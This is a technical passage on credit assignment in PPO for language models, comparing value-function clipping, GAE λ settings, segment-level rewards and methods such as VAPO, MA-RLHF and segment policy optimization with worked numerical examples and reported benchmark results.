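The value function could contribute by learning too slowly. PPO code often clips its updates as well as the policy's: once a prediction has moved a set distance from its value when the batch was sampled, the loss gives no reason to move it further. Yin and colleagues set this distance to 0.25 for segment and token rewards and left it at the default of 0.2 for response-level rewards. A prediction that has to fall from 0 to −3 needs at least 12 batches with the first setting and 15 with the second, if the clip holds exactly. (Shared weights can carry a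 prediction past the limit.)

The value function's clipping limit also differs between the segment runs (0.25) and the response-level runs (0.2), but this is probably a minor difference. The spread of the returns differs far more. If a response has 59 independent segment rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7.7. A limit of 0.25 is about 3% of that, whereas 0.2 is 20% of the standard deviation of a single normalized reward. The value function may therefore move more slowly relative to its targets with segment rewards, despite the looser limit.

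Clipping affects final-token placement and an even split about equally, because both give the same target at a segment's first token. It could matter a lot for repetition. Repeating a reward of −3 over 20 tokens adds −60 to the target, and the value function would need 240 batches to move that far at 0.25 per batch. In the meantime, long segments would keep producing huge negative advantages that a better prediction would have removed.

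Averaging the loss also dilutes penalties in long responses, but it does so under every placement, so it can't explain why one placement gave longer answers than another. The loss code Lambert shows averages first over the tokens in a response and then over responses, so a bad 20-token segment makes up 20% of a 100-token response but only 2% of a 1,000-token one. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a PPO method for long mathematical reasoning, identifies this as a cause of instability because bad patterns in long responses get too little correction. The method instead weights all tokens in the batch equally. Without that change, the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 60 to 53.

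The evidence for dilution is therefore weaker than the evidence for the result that dilution is meant to explain. Dilution occurs when λ is well below 1 and the value function is inaccurate, and it mainly affects the early tokens of long segments.

### What work on long responses adds

Since early 2025, several groups have tried to make PPO's value function work on responses of thousands of tokens. Nearly all of this work uses problems with checkable answers and a single reward at the end of the response.

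In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with λ = 0.95 and a value function initialized from a reward model. The answers became short and accuracy fell. They traced the collapse to the initialization. A reward model tends to give lower outputs on unfinished text, so its outputs rise as the response goes on. When these outputs are used as value predictions, they produce a positive temporal-difference error at nearly every token. GAE adds up these errors from each token onward, so early tokens get the most inflated advantages.

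Their remedy was value pretraining: sample responses from a fixed policy, and train the value function on the actual returns before updating the policy at all. They also used two values of λ. The value function's targets used λ = 1, so that the final reward reached every token in full and old predictions didn't leak into the targets. The policy's advantages used a smaller λ to reduce noise. With the targets fixed at λ = 1, the policy's λ had this effect on AIME accuracy:

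| λ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on a single attempt, % | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

*VAPO* kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The rule sets λ to 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.995 for 4,000. The advantage estimate therefore extends ahead by about 5% of the response's length, rather than by the same number of tokens in every response, as it would with a fixed λ. The full method scored 60 on AIME. The score fell to 45 without the rule, 33 with one λ for both purposes, and 11 without value pretraining.

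However, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that under this rule, the weight of the full return at the first token of a long response approaches e^(−1/α), whatever the length. For α = 0.05 that is about two billionths, so almost none of the final reward reaches the start of the response directly. The early tokens in *VAPO* therefore still depended almost entirely on the value function, which fits the large performance loss from skipping its pretraining. With α = 1.5 the weight is 0.51.

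Later comparisons disagree about λ = 1. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between λ = 1 and a length-dependent λ with α = 0.2, with average scores of 38.76 and 38.89 on four mathematics benchmarks. Their own method, which applies λ only at segment boundaries, scored 40.98. Wei and colleagues found that λ = 1 and α = 1.5 gave nearly identical results in simulated control tasks at every batch size. In their mathematics experiments, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO once batches reached 1,024 responses, while PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 matched GRPO at the largest sizes. Their explanation is that large batches average out noise but not bias, so relying heavily on an imperfect value function helps mostly in small batches.

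Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that any failure to reach nearly full reward would point to a fault in the training method. With a modified form of PPO's clipping, training was stable with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0.99. Training with 0.99 became stable once they limited the value function's predictions to the possible range of rewards, and improved further when they computed the value targets with λ = 1. In the final comparison, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but lost accuracy on new ones, λ = 1 was slower but didn't lose accuracy, and a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. They saw no benefit from training the value function first in this small test, so the large losses in *VAPO* may be specific to long responses or to starting from a reward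 model.

With segment rewards, the next reward is 10 or 20 tokens away instead of thousands, so less depends on λ being close to 1. Yuan and colleagues trace the habit of using λ = 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where many rewards accumulate and make returns noisy, and they argue that a single final reward has less need of noise reduction. Segment rewards also accumulate, so the need for noise reduction returns. Wei and colleagues note that the standard upper bound on the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to length when the total reward is bounded, but with the cube of length when rewards accumulate. The shorter distance to the next reward and the added noise both suggest a smaller λ for the policy than the long-response papers recommend, though no experiment in those papers tests this. In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues withheld the natural per-step rewards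 and gave a rescaled average at the end. Kang and colleagues combined GAE with a reward after each conversational turn, but their comparison with ordinary PPO changed the rewards, not λ.

Value pretraining should carry over more easily, because it needs only a fixed policy and a way to compute returns. Without pretraining, a segment reward model would be a poor starting point for the value function, because it scores one segment, while the value function has to predict the sum of all remaining segment rewards. Pretraining has to use the same reward placement as the later PPO run. For example, a value function trained on the staircase in the targets table would be 0.75 too high at token 6 if PPO then used an even split. Limiting predictions to the reward range is harder to carry over, because a sum of normalized segment rewards has no fixed range.

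### Measurements that separate the causes

The most informative quantity to log is the value function's average error (prediction minus actual return-to-go) at each position within a segment. If the value function fails to detect segment boundaries when the reward is placed on the final token, the errors will cluster on either side of those boundaries. If it fails to track a steep change in return-to-go within a segment, as might happen when the reward is repeated on every token, the errors will be largest at the start of long segments.

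Positions should be counted in tokens since the last boundary, not as fractions of the finished segment. A fraction depends on the segment's final length, which wasn't available when the value function made its prediction. Sorting by final length would make even a perfect value function look biased. In the earlier example of a segment that runs to 6 or 12 tokens, the best possible prediction of 0.375 is 0.21 too high in every short segment and 0.21 too low in every long one.

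The comparison should also use actual returns rather than the training targets. Qi and colleagues tracked explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. With λ = 0.99, the targets partly consist of the value function's own earlier predictions, so explained variance rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable.

Testing the advantages directly takes more compute. Gong and colleagues had the model finish the response 32 times from the start of a stretch of text and 32 times from its end, and used the change in average reward as a reference. They then measured how well each estimator's advantages correlated with that reference. For segment rewards, the reference should use the total reward of each finished response, including rewards on tokens before the stretch. The comparison would then reveal the credit that an even split loses. The value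 function's error can't reveal this loss, because a value function can predict its targets perfectly even when they leave out that credit.

Advantages need to be logged before and after whitening. Qi and colleagues warn that subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, and that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise once the real advantages have become small. In the twelve-token example, with predictions at zero and λ = 0.95, all twelve raw advantages are positive under both placements. If this response were the whole batch, whitening would make eight of them negative under final-token placement and six under an even split. The last token's advantage would fall from +0.60 to −0.59 under final-token placement and from +0.10 to −1.45 under an even split. That token normally ends the response, so an inaccurate value function combined with whitening could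 make the policy less likely to stop, especially under an even split. Yin and colleagues saw shorter answers with the even split than with final-token placement, so this can't have been the dominant effect in their runs.

If all segments had the same length and the value function adjusted to the larger returns, repeating a segment's reward on every token would multiply every task advantage by that length, and whitening would divide it out again. The KL penalty would still be relatively weaker, and in real text, where segment lengths vary, long segments would still get extra weight. The change of scale would not be visible in a log of only whitened advantages. Recording the raw mean and standard deviation, and the share of tokens whose advantage changes sign under whitening, would show how much of a difference between placements existed before whitening and how much whitening created.

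## Computing one advantage per segment

The placements covered so far treat each token as a PPO time step, so a segment's reward must be assigned to one or more tokens. The code can instead treat each segment as a time step, compute one advantage for it, and assign that advantage to every token in the segment.

This looks like repetition, but it doesn't inflate the total reward. The probability of a segment is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so (leaving out the context)

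A · ∇log π(segment) = A · ∇log π(y₁) + A · ∇log π(y₂) + … + A · ∇log π(yₙ)

A policy gradient that treats the segment as a single action therefore gives each token the segment's full advantage. The code assigns advantages to tokens only after computing the return-to-go, so they can't add up in that sum as repeated rewards do.

### How MA-RLHF changes the time step

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. They call the segments macro actions, an older term in reinforcement learning for a sequence of small actions that counts as one decision. The policy still writes one token at a time, and only the update changes:

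1. Cut the response into segments, by default every few tokens regardless of content.
2. Add up the token rewards in each segment, including the KL charges.
3. Combine the value function's predictions for the segment's tokens into one prediction.
4. Run ordinary GAE over the list of segments.
5. Give each segment's advantage to all its tokens.

Suppose the twelve-token example has three time steps, with β = 0.05 and a log-ratio of 0.2 on every token. The value predictions are all zero, as they might be early in training.

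| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–12 |
| Reward after KL charges | −0.52 | +0.96 | +0.54 |
| Return-to-go | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.54 |

The second advantage is 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.54 ≈ 1.47, and the first is −0.52 + 0.95 × 1.47 ≈ 0.88. Placing each reward on its segment's final token or splitting it evenly across the segment's tokens gives the same table, because step 2 adds the pieces of each reward back together. Repeating the full reward on every token would still give a different table.

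That holds only if PPO's segments match the reward model's. If PPO took five tokens per step, the steps would be tokens 1–5, 6–10 and 11–12. Before KL penalties, placing each segment's reward on its final token would give these steps rewards of −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6, while splitting it evenly across the segment's tokens would give them +0.25, +0.65 and +0.2. The first three tokens of the good phrase would also share an advantage with the clumsy opening.

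The decay from λ now applies once per segment, so with λ = 0.95 each step back reduces a reward by 5%, whether the segment has three tokens or forty. The third segment's reward reaches the first at 0.95², or 90% of its size, whereas token-level GAE would reduce a reward to 57% between token 12 and token 1. In a 200-token response with ten-token segments, a reward at the end reaches the beginning at 38% of its size, compared with 0.004% under token-level GAE.

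### Which prediction to subtract

Chai and colleagues tried three ways to combine the token predictions in step 3. One gives them equal weights, another uses only the prediction for the last token, and the third gives later tokens more weight. With the third method, the weights for a four-token segment are 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48.

If the predictions before tokens 3 to 6 are 1.3, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, as earlier, the prediction of 0.6 for the third segment is exact, and there are no KL penalties, the second segment's advantage is 1.0 + 0.6 minus the combined prediction.

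| Weights | Combined prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.35 | +0.25 |
| Later tokens count more | 1.40 | +0.20 |
| Last token only | 1.50 | +0.10 |
| First token only (not tested) | 1.30 | +0.30 |

Only the last row is free of bias. A prediction made partway through a segment already reflects the segment's earlier tokens, so subtracting it removes some of the credit those tokens earned. Suppose the value function is exact, and token k of an n-token segment raises the expected return while the other tokens don't change it. The predictions before tokens k + 1 to n include this gain, so equal weights subtract (n − k)/n of it and leave k/n in the advantage. The first of ten tokens keeps a tenth of its credit and the last keeps all of it, which is the reverse of what happens under an even split. If the code uses only the last prediction, every token before the last loses all its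 credit.

These fractions follow from the general rule about baselines. They also imply that the bias grows as the value function improves, since the predictions of a useless value function don't depend on the tokens.

In a test with five-token segments, Chai and colleagues got the highest reward model scores with equal weights, while GPT-4 rated the last-token version best for consistency and fluency. The first-token prediction would be easy to test too, because the value function already computes it.

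### One ratio in the paper, several in the code

The paper's formula for PPO's clipping uses one probability ratio per segment, which is the product of the segment's token ratios. The published code instead clips each token's ratio separately, using the segment's advantage for every token.

When all ratios equal 1, the paper's formula and the code give the same update, apart from a constant factor. They differ once the policy has moved. Suppose four tokens in a segment with a positive advantage each have a ratio of 1.1. The joint ratio is 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, which exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the paper's formula stops the update for the whole segment, while the code keeps updating all four tokens. If the token ratios are instead 1.5, 0.7, 1 and 1, the joint ratio is 1.05, so the formula clips nothing, but the code clips the first token.

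Clipping the joint ratio is very strict for long segments. A ten-token segment reaches the limit of 1.2 when each token's probability has risen by only 1.8%. If each token were clipped separately, the segment's probability could grow by a factor of up to 1.2¹⁰, about 6.2, before clipping removed the incentive on every token. Chai and colleagues made only one pass over each batch, which keeps ratios near 1, so the difference may have had little effect on their results. The two versions are likely to behave differently with several passes.

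### What the MA-RLHF results test

The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Ordinary PPO and the segment version used the same reward model and the same settings (λ = 0.95, γ = 1 and β = 0.05). On 2,000 validation posts, the segment version had an average reward model score of 1.40, compared with 0.83 for ordinary PPO. (Another table in the paper lists 1.41 and 0.84.) The segment version reached ordinary PPO's score in roughly half the training steps.

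Both policies were trained on that reward model, so its scores show only which one optimized it better. In comparisons on 50 posts, the segment version had a win rate of 78% with GPT-4 as judge and 74% with human judges, though GPT-4 and the human judges agreed only 58% of the time. On a dialogue dataset, its win rates were 58% with GPT-4 and 52% with human judges, too close to 50% to distinguish from a tie with only 50 comparisons.

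The 7-billion-parameter result on TL;DR, 2.47 for segment training against 1.90 for ordinary PPO, is harder to interpret. Chai and colleagues found segment training unstable there at β = 0.05 and lowered β to 0.01. If ordinary PPO kept 0.05, the value in their table of settings, segment training's weaker KL penalty could explain part of its lead.

All these runs used a single response-level reward, so they test the change of time step but provide no evidence about segment rewards. They also don't show why the change helped. The dataset's summaries average about 35 tokens, or seven steps of five tokens. The final reward reaches the first step at 74% of its size, compared with 17% for the first token under token-level GAE. With λ = 0.99, ordinary PPO would carry almost as much of the reward back to the start, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.95, so the comparison needs that setting as a control.

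The tests of segment length support the same conclusion. Segments of 3, 5 and 10 tokens all beat ordinary PPO on reward model score, but on TL;DR the best score came from treating the whole summary as one segment. That version can't assign credit to specific parts of the summary, so finer credit assignment can't explain why it scored best. On dialogue, where responses are longer, ten-token segments did best.

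### Sampling continuations instead of predicting values

A value function is one way to estimate how well a response is going at a segment boundary. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, a method that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, do it by sampling. From each boundary, the current policy finishes the answer nine times, and the fraction of correct answers is the estimated value. The segment's advantage is the change:

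A = V(end of segment) − V(start of segment)

If four of nine continuations are correct before a segment and seven of nine after it, the segment's advantage is the change in the fraction correct, +0.33. Yue, Dong and colleagues used the same kind of change as a reward for each reasoning step. Here the change is used directly as the advantage, so the code doesn't sum the changes or pass them through GAE.

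A new segment starts after every five cutpoints, which are tokens the policy gave a probability below 0.9. Near-certain tokens hardly change the chance of success, so a boundary among them would waste samples. For the same reason, the probability mask gives a segment's advantage only to its cutpoints and leaves the other tokens out of the update.

The mask can itself introduce bias. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the choice doesn't matter. If an earlier token gave the segment a positive advantage, the unmasked update raises the probability of whichever token the policy picks, and the two effects cancel on average. The mask removes the update when the policy picks the likely token, so the remaining updates favor the rare one.

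In practice the mask helped. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured these accuracies:

| Method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one advantage per response | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Sampled segment advantages | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The reported gains over PPO and GRPO are 6 to 12 points. The mask accounts for most of the gap to GRPO, and the lead is about 3 points when both methods use it. Placing a segment boundary every two cutpoints worked slightly better than every five, and every hundred was much worse.

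For longer reasoning, the method samples answers as a tree. Six continuations start from the question, each branches into six more, and each of those branches into six, giving 216 complete answers. A segment's value is the average result of the answers below it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the segments that branch from the same point. Every branch used to estimate these values can also serve as training data.

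They used this version to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, under different length limits.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead of 8 to 12 points at the short limits shrinks to less than one point at 32K, so the model mostly learned to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. That is useful, but it isn't the same as solving harder problems. The GRPO run also had no probability mask, and the GSM8K results suggest this could matter a good deal.

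### What sampling would cost with segment rewards

Sampling nine continuations of typical length at each boundary of a response with K equal segments produces extra text about 9(K + 1)/2 times as long as the response. That is 27 times for five segments and 230 times for fifty. The tree generates less text because its answers share beginnings. With 600-token segments and 2,048-token answers, it generates slightly under half as many tokens as 216 separate answers would.

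Noise is the bigger obstacle for segment rewards. A correct-or-incorrect reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over nine continuations has a standard error of at most 0.17. The standard deviation of a sum of segment rewards has no such limit. With 59 independent rewards still to come, each with a standard deviation of 1, averaging nine continuations gives a standard error of about 2.6, which is larger than a typical segment's own reward. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 240 continuations at that boundary, and the reward model would have to score every segment in each of them. Using a learned value function, even a mediocre one, takes far less compute.

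### When to share an advantage and when to split a reward

In the earlier two-word example, an even split made PPO favour word B over the better word A. A shared advantage correctly gives A 0.2 more than B, provided the code subtracts a prediction made before the segment. Sharing is therefore the better choice on theoretical grounds when segments are short and the value function is too poor to be useful inside them.

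A shared advantage doesn't distinguish between the tokens in a segment. In the earlier 20-token segment, an accurate token-level value function could confine the penalty to the false name, but a shared advantage gives −3 to all twenty tokens, including seventeen that came after the mistake. The penalties on those later tokens average out over the other words the policy might have picked, so they don't bias the gradient, but they add noise that grows with segment length. When segments are long and the value function is good, placing the reward on the final token and computing token-level advantages should work better than sharing one advantage or splitting the reward evenly.

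Gong and colleagues apply λ only at segment boundaries and keep a separate advantage for each token. With the predictions used above, tokens 3 to 6 get +0.3, +0.4, +0.2 and +0.1, whereas MA-RLHF with equal weights gives all four +0.25. The only change to existing PPO code is to make λ depend on whether a token is at a segment boundary. The method also avoids the baseline problem, because each token's advantage subtracts the prediction made just before that token. They reported gains for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, again with one reward per response.

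### The missing combination

Several methods from 2026 compute advantages by segment, but none of them uses a segment reward model trained on people's preferences. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a value function for models that call tools and evaluates it at segment boundaries. Writing a query and extracting the answer from the results therefore get separate advantages, which can have opposite signs, even though only the final outcome is rewarded. *SHAPE* makes its discount depend on segment length, so a longer segment needs a larger improvement to get the same advantage. In MA-RLHF, segment length doesn't affect the discount because γ is 1.

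The nearest match is *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which gives each block of text its own reward and its own advantage. For example, a solution might get one reward and the model's reflection on it another. But programs check the results, the method has no value function, and each block is trained only on its own reward, so the opening in the twelve-token example would get no credit or blame for what followed it. *SD-GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, reports that the earlier segment-level methods were applied to mathematics, code and text-based agent tasks.

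Trying the combination on preference data would take little new code. Yin and colleagues' pipeline already has the segment boundaries and one normalized reward per segment before it divides the rewards among tokens. The new code would include each segment's KL penalties in its reward, subtract the value predicted before the segment's first token, and run GAE over the segments.
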